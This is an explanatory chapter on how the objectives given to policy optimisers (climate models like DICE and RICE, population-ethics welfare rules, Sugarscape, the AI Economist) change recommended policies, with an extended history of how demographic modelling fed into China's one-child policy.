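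Lang proposes to treat the lack of transfers as a constraint and count every person equally in the objective. In theory this could make the best climate policy stricter or weaker, because poor countries suffer more from warming but also find it harder to pay for emissions cuts. He ran RICE with and without equal weights. With one world carbon price, counting people equally raised the 2025 price by about 15%. The main reason was Africa, which has the highest damage from extra warming and the fastest population growth. The best price for Africa was more than twice the best price for the United States.

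When Lang also allowed carbon prices to differ, they rose in rich regions and fell in poor ones, and total emissions were 21% lower than with Negishi weights. Different prices could encourage factories to move to countries with weaker rules, though he argues that border charges and binding emission limits can prevent this. Gazzotti, Emmerling and colleagues, in *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, used a model with more than 50 regions and found that inequality between countries remains even under economically optimal climate policies.

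### What could evidence settle?

A disagreement is empirical if some observation could in principle settle it. Disagreements about the damage at 3 °C of warming, future growth, the cost of clean energy and the riskiness of climate investments are empirical, though the decisive observations may come too late to be useful. The choice of the pure time discount rate $\delta$ is a moral question, except for the part that reflects the chance of extinction. Whether to prioritise total welfare or the welfare of the worst off is also a moral question.

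The parameter $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight on an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. Its value combines an empirical judgement about how much an extra dollar improves the life of someone twice as rich with an ethical judgement about how much further priority the poor should have. In climate policy, a higher $\eta$ gives more weight to poor countries today but less to future generations, if those generations are richer. Someone who cares strongly about inequality could therefore favour either faster or slower emissions cuts.

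In the 2023 draft of DICE, empirical and moral disagreements change the optimal level of warming by similar amounts. Tripling the assumed damage lowers it by 0.8 °C, and reducing the discount rate from 4% to 2% lowers it by about 0.7 °C. Better climate research could narrow the range of damage estimates, but it would not settle which $\delta$ a government should use.

Negishi weights build a political forecast into the value placed on people's well-being. The forecast is that rich countries would not agree to large transfers. It may be wrong, and a minister reading the recommended carbon price is unlikely to notice it. An analyst could instead state the forecast openly as a constraint on transfers, then relax the constraint to see what larger transfers would achieve.

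## What if the policy changes how many people there are?

The welfare rules in the previous section weigh gains and losses among a fixed set of people. Many policies change how many people are born, how long they live or where they settle, so the objective also needs a rule for how much the number of people matters. Average and total welfare are the most common choices, and they can lead to opposite policies.

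Suppose a country has 50 million people with a welfare of 8 and 50 million with a welfare of 4. Welfare here measures how well a life goes, and a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Population | Average | Total (millions) | Total above a critical level of 3 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million at 8 and 50 million at 4 | 6 | 600 | 300 |
| Only the 50 million at 8 | 8 | 400 | 250 |
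| Both groups and 50 million more at 1 | 4.3 | 650 | 200 |

The average is highest without the second group, and the total is highest with the extra people at 1. The score in the last column is highest for the country's current population.

### Averages, totals and critical levels

An average can rise simply because badly off people are absent. The average in the second row is a third higher than in the first, although nobody is better off and the missing people would have had lives worth living. *Should vegans have children?*, an article on the ethics of having children, gives a more extreme case in which the average view ranks a world of two perfectly happy people above a world with the same two and a million others who are almost as happy.

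A total has the opposite fault, because enough lives that are barely worth living can outweigh any number of excellent ones. Ten billion people at a welfare of 8 have a total of 80 billion, and slightly more than 800 billion people at 0.1 would have a larger total. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion in 1984. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Ryberg, 2019) quotes the claim that the larger population would be better "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living". The Dutch project that optimised World2 had this kind of objective, quality of life multiplied by population.

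The repugnant conclusion is hard to avoid because each step towards it seems reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out the argument, here with invented numbers:

1. Population A has 100 million people at 8.
2. Population A+ has the same people at 8 and another 100 million at 2. The extra lives are worth living and harm nobody, so A+ does not seem worse than A.
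3. Population B has 200 million people at 5.5. The average in A+ is 5, so B has both a higher average and more equality, and it seems better than A+.
4. If B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.
5. Repeating these steps leads to a vast population at a welfare just above 0.

Critical-level views block the second step. They count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above a set level $a$:

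$$W = \sum_i (w_i - a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the welfare of person $i$. With $a = 3$, each person at 8 adds 5 to the score, each person at 4 adds 1, and each person at 1 subtracts 2. This is why the starting population scores best in the table.

Parfit (2016) pointed out that these views still lead to a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion. With a critical level of 3, slightly more than 500 billion people at 3.1 score better than ten billion at 8. Adding people with worthwhile lives can also lower the score. Adding 50 million people at 1 lowers it by 100 million, while adding 10 million people at −5, whose lives are full of suffering, lowers it by only 80 million. An optimiser choosing between the two would add the people who suffer. Maximising the average leads to the same choice, since the average falls to 4.3 in the first case and to 5 in the second.

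Other formulas are meant to combine the advantages of a total and an average. *Population Ethics*, an online introduction to the subject, describes variable value theories, which resemble a total when the population is small and an average when it is large. For a large country or the whole world, such a formula may therefore have the same faults as an average. Philosophers have not agreed on any rule, so an analyst who lets an optimiser change the population has to choose one that many informed people reject.

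### Deaths and missing births

Preventing a birth and ending a life are very different acts, but an objective treats them alike if it scores only the people alive at the end of a simulation. Such a score leaves out both people who died early and people who were never born. In the example, the average rises from 6 to 8 in both cases. An optimiser that controlled the health budget could therefore raise the average by closing clinics in poor districts.

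A total added up over many years does register an early death, because the person contributes nothing afterwards. *Verification Results for Age-Structured Models of Economic-Epidemics Dynamics* (2020), a mathematical study of epidemic policy, uses an objective of this type. Its planner decides how freely people of each age may move about, which affects how many die. The study sets the well-being of the dead and of the never-born alike to zero and maximises

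$$\int_{0}^{\infty}\!\int_{0}^{\bar a} e^{-\rho t}\, n(a,t)^{\nu}\, u(c,\theta)\; da\, dt$$

where $n(a,t)$ is the number of people of age $a$ at time $t$, $\bar a$ is the highest age, $c$ is consumption per person, $\theta$ is freedom of movement and $\rho$ is the discount rate. When $\nu$ is 1, the objective is total well-being. If $\nu$ were 0, the number of people would drop out of the formula. The deaths of half an age group would then not directly lower the score, and could even raise it if the survivors had more to consume.

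Even with $\nu$ at 1, new births can make up for deaths. The forum post *Weak repugnant conclusion need not be so repugnant given fixed resources* rejects total utilitarianism partly for this reason, since on that view a painless surprise killing does no harm if an equally happy person is born. Defenders can reply that real killings also cause fear and grief, but few policy models include either.

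One way to distinguish deaths from missing births is to score the whole life of everyone who lived during the simulation, including those who died. Suppose each person in the first group has a welfare of 8 a year for 80 years, or 640 in total, and each person in the second group has 4 a year for 80 years, or 320.

| What happens to the second group | Average among people alive at the end | Average lifetime welfare of everyone who lived |
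|---|---|---|
| They live to 80 | 6 | 480 |
| They are never born | 8 | 640 |
| They die at 40 | 8 | 400 |

The lifetime average falls when people die early, as it should, but it still rises when worse-off people are never born. A lifetime total still allows extra people to offset early deaths. The 50 million early deaths lose 8 billion units of welfare, and 25 million extra people living for 80 years at 4 units a year would add the same amount.

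The search therefore still needs a constraint that no policy may raise mortality. It should apply to each age group and district separately, so that longer lives in a rich city cannot offset infant deaths in a poor village. A very strict version could rule out every policy, since even a new railway slightly raises somebody's risk of dying. Officials would then have to state openly how large an increase they will accept. The score should also keep counting people who leave the country, or the optimiser could raise the average by driving poor people out.

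Years of Good Life, the indicator that Kuhn and colleagues use, provides part of this protection. It falls when death rates rise, and a fall in births does not directly change it. But it also depends on the share of living people who are out of poverty, which can rise when many poor people die. An objective based on it would therefore still need the constraint on deaths.

### How climate models value population

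Like DICE, other leading climate models take population as given. The number of people still affects the policies they recommend, because their objectives multiply average well-being in each period by population. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, tested how much this matters. They ran the 2013 version of DICE with several population forecasts and two objectives:

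$$W_{\text{total}} = \sum_t \frac{L_t}{(1+\delta)^t}\,u(c_t), \qquad W_{\text{average}} = \sum_t \frac{1}{(1+\delta)^t}\,u(c_t)$$

Here $L_t$ is population, $u(c_t)$ is the well-being of the average person and $\delta$ is the pure rate of time preference. The second objective averages well-being within each period. A stricter version would average over everyone who has ever lived, so whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how good life was in the Stone Age.

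The high and low forecasts, based on United Nations projections, assume half a child more and half a child fewer per woman, respectively, than the medium one. The best carbon price in 2025 was 85% higher under the high forecast than under the low one with the total objective, but only 5% higher with the average objective.

A larger population affects the total objective by producing more emissions and by increasing the number of people whom warming will harm. Scovronick and colleagues separated these effects by using one population forecast for the economy and another for the objective. For the next few decades, the carbon price depended mostly on the forecast in the objective. The forecast in the economy became more important only towards the end of the century.

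Population growth therefore works like a lower discount rate. If population grows by 1% a year, the weight on each later year's average well-being grows at the same rate, which cancels out a $\delta$ of 1%. Switching between the high and low forecasts changed the best policy about as much as moving $\delta$ from 0.1% to 1.5%, the values used by Stern and by the 2007 version of DICE. Economists have argued about $\delta$ for decades, but climate economists have paid far less attention to the choice between average and total welfare.

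The best policy also allowed less warming when the population was larger, because the same amount of warming harmed more people. An earlier study with the 1994 version of DICE found the opposite. Scovronick and colleagues trace that result to an error in the old model that made the cost of eliminating emissions rise over time when it should have fallen.

They then compared the value of the population paths themselves, with the best climate policy for each path. The medium path is set at 100:

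| Objective | High population | Medium population | Low population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |
| Total, critical level of $3,775 a year | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Total, critical level of about $730 a year | 144.0 | 100 | 71.1 |

Ranking the paths by average well-being slightly favours the one with fewer people, while ranking them by total well-being strongly favours the high-population path. The critical level of $3,775 is the income at which the standard DICE formula gives a well-being of zero. If the level were $10,000, the high-population path would still rank higher, because later generations in the model are richer than that. The two paths tie at a critical level of $43,915, roughly Britain's GDP per head at the time.

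None of these critical levels changes the best carbon price, because the optimiser cannot change the population. A modeller could therefore choose an absurd level without noticing. With $\eta$ at 2, for example, the DICE formula in the previous section makes each person's well-being $-1/c$, which ranks incomes correctly but is always negative. If the optimiser could choose the population, it would choose to have nobody alive, because the total would then be zero rather than negative.

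The results also weaken a common argument for slower population growth. With a limit of 2 °C and the total objective, moving from the medium to the low path would save about $61 billion on emissions cuts in 2030 and $157 billion in 2050. But under the same objective, the low path is worth only 40% as much as the medium one. Under the average objective, the low path is better than the medium one, but it saves almost nothing in the next few decades. Scovronick and colleagues conclude that a standard climate model can support slower population growth as a climate policy only if it uses something like the average objective, or if a smaller population brings large benefits that the model omits.

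### Would fewer births reduce warming?

More recent work suggests that births have little effect on the climate. Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, compared a forecast in which the world population shrinks with one in which it stabilises above today's level. The populations differ by billions in 2200, but the temperatures differ by less than 0.1 °C.

Changes in birth rates take decades to have much effect on population size, as Kuruc (2026) explains for a general audience in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*. About three quarters of the people who will live in the United States in 2050 were born before 2026, so a 10% drop in births would reduce the 2050 population by only about 2.5%. In the stable-population scenario, every country with fertility below replacement level (about two children per woman) returns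 to that level at once. Even this unrealistic change makes the world population only 17% larger in 2100. If emissions per person had fallen by three quarters by then, the extra people would add yearly emissions equal to only about 4% of today's.

The result assumes that emissions per person keep falling, but not quickly. In the main scenario, warming reaches nearly 3.5 °C by 2100. In the worst cases, where heavy emissions continue through the next century, the larger population adds as much as a third of a degree, but warming is about 6 °C even with the smaller population.

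Casey and Galor (2017), in *Is faster economic growth compatible with reductions in carbon emissions?*, concluded more hopefully that lower fertility can raise income per head and reduce emissions at the same time. According to Budolfson and colleagues, their simulation cut annual emissions by 35% by 2100. Both findings can be true, because warming depends on all the carbon dioxide people have ever emitted, and a large percentage cut in one late year may be a small part of that total. Budolfson and colleagues also argue that some rival studies let population change too fast. One compares worlds of 8 billion and 12 billion people in 2060, while the United Nations gives a 95% range of 9.7 to 10.7 billion.

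The 0.1 °C figure comes from an experiment that raises fertility where it is already low, so it does not test slower growth in countries where fertility is still high. Scovronick and colleagues did lower fertility everywhere, and found that this reduced emissions more when climate policy was weaker. With the same effort to cut emissions, the low-fertility path produced 3% less carbon dioxide than the medium path if that effort was enough to hold warming to 2 °C on the medium path, 11% less if it was enough for 3 °C, and 37% less with no climate policy. The two studies share authors, and the 2025 one is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed and was partly funded by the Musk Foundation.

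Budolfson and colleagues also argue that a larger population would eventually raise average income, because more people produce more ideas. In their model this gain far exceeds the extra climate damage, although income per head is lower for the first few decades because children cost money before they work. Kuruc adds that the cost of a sea wall or of removing a given amount of carbon from the air does not depend on how many taxpayers share it. If they are right, even the average objective would favour more people. The climate result follows mainly from the slow pace of population change, but the income result depends on how many new ideas extra people produce, which is much harder to measure.

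### Should population be a lever?

There is a strong case for never letting an optimiser set the population. Births and deaths are not government actions, the best number of people depends on a moral choice that data cannot settle, and the climate benefit of fewer births would mostly arrive too late. Scovronick and colleagues also cite past population programmes that harmed people, especially in developing countries, and sometimes had little effect on population growth. China's one-child policy is the best-known case of a government acting on population targets. *Climate change and population*, an article by demographers, highlights free choice, human rights and social justice as limits on any attempt to reduce emissions by influencing people's decisions about having children.

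But ignoring population would also be a mistake, because governments run schools and clinics that affect how many children people have. *Net benefit of smaller human populations to environmental integrity* criticises the policymakers' summary of the latest United Nations climate assessment for not mentioning population, although the full report did. Other researchers focus on measures that give people more choice. Scovronick and colleagues cite estimates that providing modern contraception to all women in developing countries would cost about $5 billion a year more than current spending, and that a good education for every child in poorer countries would cost about $40 billion more. They also cite a forecast that the world would have 8.2 to 8.7 billion people in 2100 if countries met the United Nations development goals, largely because parents would freely choose smaller families.

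Such measures may be worthwhile whatever happens to the population. Kuhn and colleagues simulated a world in which girls' enrolment in primary and secondary school doubles by 2030 and far more women have paid work. In their model, fertility depends on income and schooling. By 2100, women aged 20 could expect about seven more good years of life, and there were gains in all three futures tested. The simulation assumes that the extra girls enrol and does not estimate the cost of enrolling them, so it supports the goal more than any particular programme.

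An analyst can study these programmes by varying the school and clinic budgets, but the objective should not reward changes in births, whichever welfare rule the analyst prefers. An objective based on average welfare could reward officials for pressing poor women to have fewer children, while one based on total welfare could reward them for withholding contraception, or for keeping girls out of school if that led to more births. The analyst should therefore add a constraint that rules out any measure that punishes people for the number of children they have or denies them contraception.

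An objective that leaves out births can still reward a policy for reducing them, because fewer births also reduce total emissions and the demand for food. The analyst can remove this reward by calculating those outcomes with the same population forecast for every option. A programme's score then depends on its other effects, such as preventing deaths in childbirth or keeping girls in school.

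## How did population modelling shape China's one-child policy?

In 1979 and 1980, a group led by the Chinese missile engineer Song Jian calculated an ideal population for China and the birth rate that would reach it. The government then limited most couples to one child. No other country has come so close to putting a calculated optimum population into practice, although scholars disagree about how much the calculation influenced the decision.

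### From missile guidance to birth rates

Song was an expert in cybernetics, the study of how to control complex systems, and had trained in the Soviet Union. According to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010), he was a protégé of Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, whose support helped Song become influential.

In the spring of 1975, Song visited what is now the University of Twente in the Netherlands. His host was Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician who had also worked on the Dutch World2 project. Olsder told Waning, in *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, that they ran out of conversation, went to the campus bar and began discussing his group's research on population, which immediately interested Song. The group had imagined an island without migration and asked how changing the number of births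 could correct its age structure.

Song and Olsder met again in 1978 at a control theory congress in Helsinki, where Song also encountered the population research associated with the Club of Rome, the group behind *The Limits to Growth*. Olsder didn't learn what Song had done with the model until 2008, when a journalist told him about a book on the subject.

Song and his colleague Li Guangyuan presented computer projections for six scenarios at a national symposium in Chengdu. Guo, Yi and Zhang (2026), in *From Birth Control to Pronatalism*, date the symposium to 1979, while some other accounts put it in 1980. The highest projection was 4 billion people by 2080 if women continued to have three children each. (China Daily, a state newspaper, gives the date as 2050.)

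Song's group also calculated that the ideal population a century ahead was 650 to 700 million, about two thirds of China's population at the time. By their calculations, the best way to reach it was to reduce births to one child per couple by 1985, stay at that level for 20 to 40 years, then slowly return to the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman.

On 11 February 1980, an editorial in the *People's Daily* called one child per couple the "only and best way" to reduce the coming peak in births. On 25 September, the Communist Party published an open letter to its members, which Guo and colleagues treat as the formal start of the national policy.

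### How the model works

A model of this kind divides the population by age and moves everyone forward one year at a time:

$$p_{a+1}(t+1) = (1 - m_a)\,p_a(t), \qquad B(t) = \beta(t) \sum_a f_a\, h_a\, p_a(t)$$

$p_a(t)$ is the number of people aged $a$ in year $t$, and $m_a$ is the share of them who die within the year. $B(t)$ is the number of births, $f_a$ is the share of people aged $a$ who are female, and $h_a$ is the share of a woman's children that she has at age $a$. The policy variable is $\beta(t)$, the average number of children per woman. The optimiser searches for the path of $\beta$ that brings the total population to the target by the chosen date.

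The Dutch version treated the number of births as the variable to control. In *Population Planning; a Distributed Time Optimal Control Problem*, Olsder and Strijbos looked for the fastest way to move from one age profile to a smaller one. With no other conditions, the answer is trivial. Births drop at once to the number the smaller population needs, and the change is complete when everyone born earlier has died.

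They therefore added the constraint that people of working age must always make up at least a given share of the population. In their simplest example, everyone lives to the same age, say 80, people under 40 count as workers, and workers must make up at least a third of the population. Births can then halve immediately, again after 40 years and once more after 80. The population falls to an eighth of its original size in 160 years. Without the constraint, the same reduction would take 80 years.

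A hypothetical country illustrates why a population keeps growing after births fall, and how the target affects the policy. It has 500 million people under 25, 300 million aged 25 to 49 and 200 million aged 50 to 74. Everyone dies at 75, and those currently under 25 have all their children within the next 25 years.

| Children per couple | Population after 25 years (millions) | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years | Share aged 50 or over after 50 years |
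|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,550 | 2,375 | 3,563 | 5,344 | 21% |
| Two | 1,300 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 33% |
| One for 25 years, then two | 1,050 | 1,000 | 750 | 750 | 50% |
| 1.5 for 75 years, then two | 1,175 | 1,156 | 867 | 703 | 43% |

With two children per couple, the population still grows by half because the young generation is much larger than the older ones, an effect demographers call momentum.

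The last two rows both come close to Song's target, but only one has a one-child limit. If half of all couples had one child and half had two, the population after a century would be slightly lower than under the strict limit, and the country would age less sharply, but the population would peak at a higher level and the restrictions would last three times as long. A population target set a century ahead therefore doesn't by itself require one child per couple. The one-child limit becomes the best policy if the objective also rewards speed or a low peak and does not penalise restricting families.

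### What the calculation assumed and omitted

Such a model is most reliable when it projects how the existing population will age, since everyone who will be 30 in twenty years is already alive. Concern about growth was reasonable. *Population and Employment in China* (Keyfitz, 1982) estimated that even if births had fallen to replacement level in 1980, China would have 1,222 million people in 2000 and more than 1.5 billion by 2075.

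The starting figures were less certain. Keyfitz, a demographer at Harvard, treated all statements about the size and growth of China's population as provisional until the census of June 1982, two years after the policy began. The four medium forecasts he listed for 2000 ranged from 1,155 to 1,329 million.

Song's projections relied on guesses about future birth rates. The highest projection assumed three children per woman for a century, but according to Guo and colleagues, the rate had already fallen from about six in 1970 to less than three in 1978. The projection was correct for a constant birth rate, but it would have been a poor forecast.

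The ideal population was the least certain figure. To calculate it, modellers had to assume how much food, water and energy China could supply in a hundred years and how well people should live. Even with perfect forecasts of supply, they would still have faced a moral choice between maximising average welfare and maximising total welfare.

A population target also leaves out how a government reaches it. In the equations, $\beta$ can fall to 1, but nothing represents fines, sterilisations or forced abortions. The equations also omit parents' wishes, although many rural families needed children to work on the farm and support them in old age. The share of girls, $f_a$, is an input that does not depend on how strict the limit is, but parents who wanted a son and could have only one child had a reason to avoid having a daughter.

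The effect on ageing was foreseeable. The Dutch constraint would have limited it, and Keyfitz warned in 1982 that one-child families would produce "a very awkward age distribution" around 2040, when the large generation of the 1960s would be old. Olsder and Strijbos also mention a minimum level of fertility as a constraint, but they had not studied it. They state that their paper is not about the social and political problems of managing a population.

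### Did the model decide the policy?

In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh gives the model a central role. She argues that Song redefined China's population problem, created the plan for one child in nearly every family, and persuaded the leaders that it was the only solution. In her account, the prestige of defence science gave him the confidence and resources to do this, and the appearance of scientific decision-making broke a political deadlock. Guo and colleagues also call the scientists' intervention a pivotal catalyst, but they rely on her work, so their view does not independently confirm hers.

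The sequence of events partly supports her. The rules of the 1970s had allowed two children, or three in the countryside, so limiting nearly everyone to one was a large step. The senior leaders Zhao Ziyang and Hu Yaobang doubted that it was feasible. Song reportedly won over many officials at a secret meeting in April 1980.

The demographers Wang Feng, Cai Yong and Gu Baochang disagree with Greenhalgh. In Brookings' *Population, Policy, and Politics*, they conclude that the idea for the policy came from Party leaders and that the scientists supplied supporting evidence. Another demographer, Daniel Goodkind, compares Song's group to expert witnesses for a government that had already made up its mind. Liang Zhongtang, who took part in the Chengdu discussions and became the leading critic of the one-child limit within the system, also thinks Greenhalgh gives Song too much weight.

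Evidence from the 1970s supports the critics' account of the policy's origin. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) shows that the government set numerical targets for population growth in 1971, long before Song's projections. Local officials kept records of women's menstrual cycles to detect unapproved pregnancies. They also threatened to refuse to register unauthorised babies, which would have cut them off from food rations and schooling. Between 1978 and 1979, the number of female sterilisations rose from 2.51 million to 5.29 million and abortions from 5.39 million to 7.86 million. Some regions were already rewarding couples who stopped at one child and punishing those who had a third.

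The leaders also had an economic reason to want fewer births. Marketplace (2010), drawing on Greenhalgh's book, reports that Deng Xiaoping inherited a country that was very poor per head and used population control to pursue his economic goals. Income per head is total income divided by population, so trying to raise it can favour a smaller population even without Song's model.

Most likely, the model affected how quickly China adopted the policy and how few exceptions it allowed, but was not the reason China restricted births. Olsder thinks China would have adopted the policy anyway, perhaps at a different time or in a slightly different form, though he had no part in China's decisions.

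The case can show only a limited amount about optimisation, because nobody can observe what China's leaders would have done without the projections. The coercion cannot be attributed to an optimiser either, because the state had built its system of enforcement without one and had the power to use it. The case does show how a calculated target can narrow a debate. Once officials had accepted 650 to 700 million as the ideal population and wanted to reach it quickly, one child per couple looked like a scientific result. Critics of the target had to argue against some of the country's most respected scientists.

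### What happened to births

Most of the fall in births came before the policy. Annual births dropped from over 27 million in 1970 to about 17 million in 1978. Whyte and colleagues calculate that as much as three quarters of the decline in fertility since 1970 took place before 1980. The birth control campaign of the 1970s caused only part of this earlier decline. Guo and colleagues cite one estimate of about half and another of around 30%.

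After 1980 births rose again, partly because the large generation of the 1960s was reaching childbearing age. Rural resistance was strong, and in 1984 the government began to let some rural couples have a second child, in some provinces only if the first was a girl. The nearly universal limit that Song had recommended lasted about four years. Births exceeded 22 million a year between 1985 and 1991.

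In 1991 the government began judging officials partly on birth control, and provinces refused promotion to those who missed their targets. Fertility soon fell below replacement level. One study cited by Guo and colleagues attributes nearly half of the decline in the 1990s to this rule. Whyte and colleagues attribute most of the decline since 1980 to economic development. The estimates cover different periods, but they leave the size of the policy's effect uncertain.

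The damage to the sex ratio is clearer. About 105 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. Chinese censuses recorded about 108 in 1982, 118 in 2010 and 111 in 2020. Researchers disagree about whether the campaign of the 1970s had already started the imbalance. A preference for sons existed long before either policy, but the one-child limit gave parents a stronger reason to act on it, through sex-selective abortion and sometimes by abandoning or killing baby girls.

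Chinese officials have often said that the policy prevented 400 million births, a figure from the family planning commission, which enforced the policy. In the 1990s its researchers extended the 1950–1970 trend in birth rates and projected 28.4 births per 1,000 people in 1998, compared with an actual rate of 15.6. With about 1.25 billion people, that is a difference of about 16 million births in that year alone. The researchers added up such differences over the whole period.

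This method attributes everything that changed after 1970 to birth control, including the effects of schooling, city life and rising incomes. It also includes the fertility decline of the 1970s, which the one-child policy can't have caused. The figure is an extrapolation from a period when China was much poorer, and it is weak evidence of what the policy achieved. Wang, Cai and Gu reject it, as do Whyte and colleagues.

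### Why the limit lasted until 2015

The policy also damaged the data that officials needed to judge it. Parents and local officials could face penalties for unauthorised births, so both had reasons to hide them. When a survey found 1.65 children per woman in 1991 and 1.52 in 1992, most experts assumed that families were concealing births. The government kept using a figure of about 1.8 and warning that births might rebound. Estimates based on the 2020 census indicate that fertility had fallen below 1.5 by the late 1990s. Guo and colleagues conclude that this overestimate delayed reform by more than ten years.

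In another forecast, a research team estimated that annual births would have peaked at 49.95 million if every couple had been allowed two children from 2012. Influenced by this work, the government began the reform more cautiously in 2013, allowing a second child only where at least one parent was an only child. About 11 million couples qualified, but ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014) reports that only 700,000 had applied by August 2014. All couples could have two children from January 2016, and annual births reached only about 18 million in 2016 and 2017. In *The End of China's One-Child Policy* (2016), Wang, Gu and Cai criticise parts of the academic community for misinforming policymakers.

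In 2021 China allowed couples to have three children and abolished the fines for additional births. Since 2025 it has paid parents 3,600 yuan (about $500) a year for each child under three, and public kindergartens have begun to waive fees for the final year before school. Guo and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that these measures were far too small.

Song's plan had two stages, a rapid fall to one child per couple and then, after 20 to 40 years, a gradual return to replacement level. The second stage has not happened. Fertility was about 1.0 in 2023, and fewer than 8 million babies were born in 2025, forty years after Song's target date for one child per couple. People aged 65 or over made up 15.9% of the population in 2025, up from 5.6% in 1990. High costs and the difficulty of combining children with a career explain part of the low birth rate. Guo and colleagues also cite evidence that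 people who grew up in one-child families want fewer children themselves. The model allowed $\beta$ to rise as easily as it fell and did not include the policy's effect on how many children parents wanted.

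## How much does the recommended policy change with the objective?

Researchers can test how much an objective matters by keeping a model and its levers fixed, changing only the objective and running the search again. Any difference between the resulting policies then comes from the objective or from chance in the search. The AYS climate studies and the two-index project in World3 used this method. Several studies from 2021 to 2026 report how much the recommended policies change and who loses when they do.

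### Equality among two survivors

Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, searched for the best environmental policy in Sugarscape, an agent-based model from the 1990s. In their version, 200 agents live on a grid whose cells grow two resources, sugar and spice. At each step an agent looks in four directions, moves to the free cell that would most improve its welfare and harvests everything there. It trades with agents it meets if both gain, and it dies if it runs out of either resource.

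Harvesting and eating sugar pollutes the cell where it happens:

$$p_t = p_{t-1} + \beta\,(s + \rho)$$

Here $p_t$ is the pollution in a cell at step $t$, $s$ is the sugar harvested there, $\rho$ is the agent's rate of sugar consumption and $\beta$ is the pollution rate, set at 20%. Pollution lowers the agents' welfare and drives them away from dirty cells.

The search varied three policies: a tax on sugar trades, a tax on eating sugar that is returned to the agent as spice, and a pollution cap. When a cell's pollution is above the cap, agents cannot harvest sugar there but receive a little spice instead. The formula has no term for cleaning, so as written a closed cell never reopens.

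The optimiser used Bayesian optimisation, a method for models that are too slow to run very often. It fits a surrogate to the policies tested so far, then tests the policy with the largest expected improvement:

$$EI(p) = E\big[\max(J(p) - J_{\text{best}},\, 0)\big]$$

If a policy's predicted score equals the best score so far, $J_{\text{best}}$, its expected improvement is 0.40 when the standard error is 1 and 1.20 when it is 3. The method therefore favours uncertain policies, whereas the penalties described earlier count against them. This is harmless here because the program runs each chosen policy in the full simulation before accepting it. Each search tested 105 policies and scored each one by its average over 150 runs of 500 steps.

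| Objective | Trade tax | Consumption tax | Pollution cap (6 to 15) | Average welfare | Agents alive at the end | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 10% | 0% | 13.27 | 49.10 | 13% | 0.39 |
| Welfare | 0% | 83% | 9.13 | 93.22 | 8% | 0.32 |
| Equality | 0% | 30% | 6 | 31.53 | 1% | 0.16 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same to nearly 1 when one person has everything. Compared with the policy that was best for survival, the equality policy reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.39 to 0.16, and the welfare policy raised average welfare from 49.10 to 93.22. The survival policy kept only about 26 of the 200 agents alive, slightly more than with no policy, and the equality policy kept about two alive.

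Munson and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient from the survivors alone, so an agent that dies drops out of the measure. Very small groups also tend to have low coefficients. With two survivors, the coefficient is 0.16 when one is nearly twice as well off as the other, and with one survivor it is always 0, meaning perfect equality.

The dead can be put back into the measure by giving each of them a welfare of zero. If $s$ is the share of agents alive and $G$ is the coefficient among them, the coefficient for everyone is

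$$G_{\text{all}} = 1 - s\,(1 - G)$$

This gives about 0.92 for the survival policy, 0.95 for the welfare policy and 0.99 for the equality policy. The policy with the best score among survivors has the worst score among all 200 agents.

The equality search also set the pollution cap to its lowest allowed value, 6. Munson and colleagues had chosen that minimum because caps much lower than 6 killed every agent in most of their earlier runs, so it acted as a crude constraint on deaths.

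Changing the objective from average to total welfare would not have saved more agents. If the welfare figures cover only the living, 16 survivors at 93.22 have a total welfare of about 1,490, while 26 survivors at 49.10 have about 1,280. The policy with fewer survivors therefore scores higher on both average and total welfare. Protecting the other ten agents would require an objective or constraint that accounts for deaths directly.

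Survival and welfare conflicted less when the search had fewer policy levers, so a badly chosen objective could do less damage. When Munson and colleagues repeated the search with the trade tax as the only lever, switching the objective from survival to welfare lowered the share of agents who survived from just under 14% to about 11% and raised average welfare from about 48 to 56. With all three levers, the same switch lowered survival from 13% to 8%.

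They also tested whether the best policy depends on circumstances, such as the pollution rate or the least wealth that an agent can start with. If the score splits into two separate parts,

$$f(x, \theta) = g_1(x) + g_2(\theta)$$

then the same policy $x$ is best whatever the circumstances $\theta$ are. The simulated data contradicted such a split for the pollution rate and for the agents' maximum needs, under all three objectives. For starting wealth, the data contradicted it only when the objective was welfare. So the objective can also affect which facts about a society a planner needs to know. The test has a gap, though, because the best policy can stay the same even when the score does not split. If the score to be minimised is $\theta x^2$ and $\theta$ is positive, the best $x$ is always 0.

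Munson and colleagues present Sugarscape as a test of the method. The model represents no real country, so the table isn't advice about pollution. They also warn against taking the model's link between deaths and equality at face value, and suggest adding constraints and handling several objectives at once in later work.

### The price of putting health first

Trott and colleagues built their pandemic simulation as part of the AI Economist, a Salesforce Research project that trains a simulated government at the same time as the people or states it governs. An earlier part of the project designed income taxes. When the government changed its tax rates, the simulated workers learned to behave differently, and the government then had to adjust the rates again. Trott and colleagues report that the learned taxes improved both equality and productivity, though again only in simulation.

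In the pandemic study, each state and the federal government had an objective of the same form:

$$F = \alpha H + (1 - \alpha) E$$

$H$ is a health score based on deaths, $E$ is an economic score based on output, and $\alpha$ is the weight on health. $H$ is 0 and $E$ is 1 under the fewest restrictions, and the values are reversed under the strictest. The researchers first inferred the weights from what governments had done, then multiplied the ratio $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by different amounts and trained new policies. If a government started with equal weights of 0.5, multiplying the ratio by four would raise $\alpha$ to 0.8.

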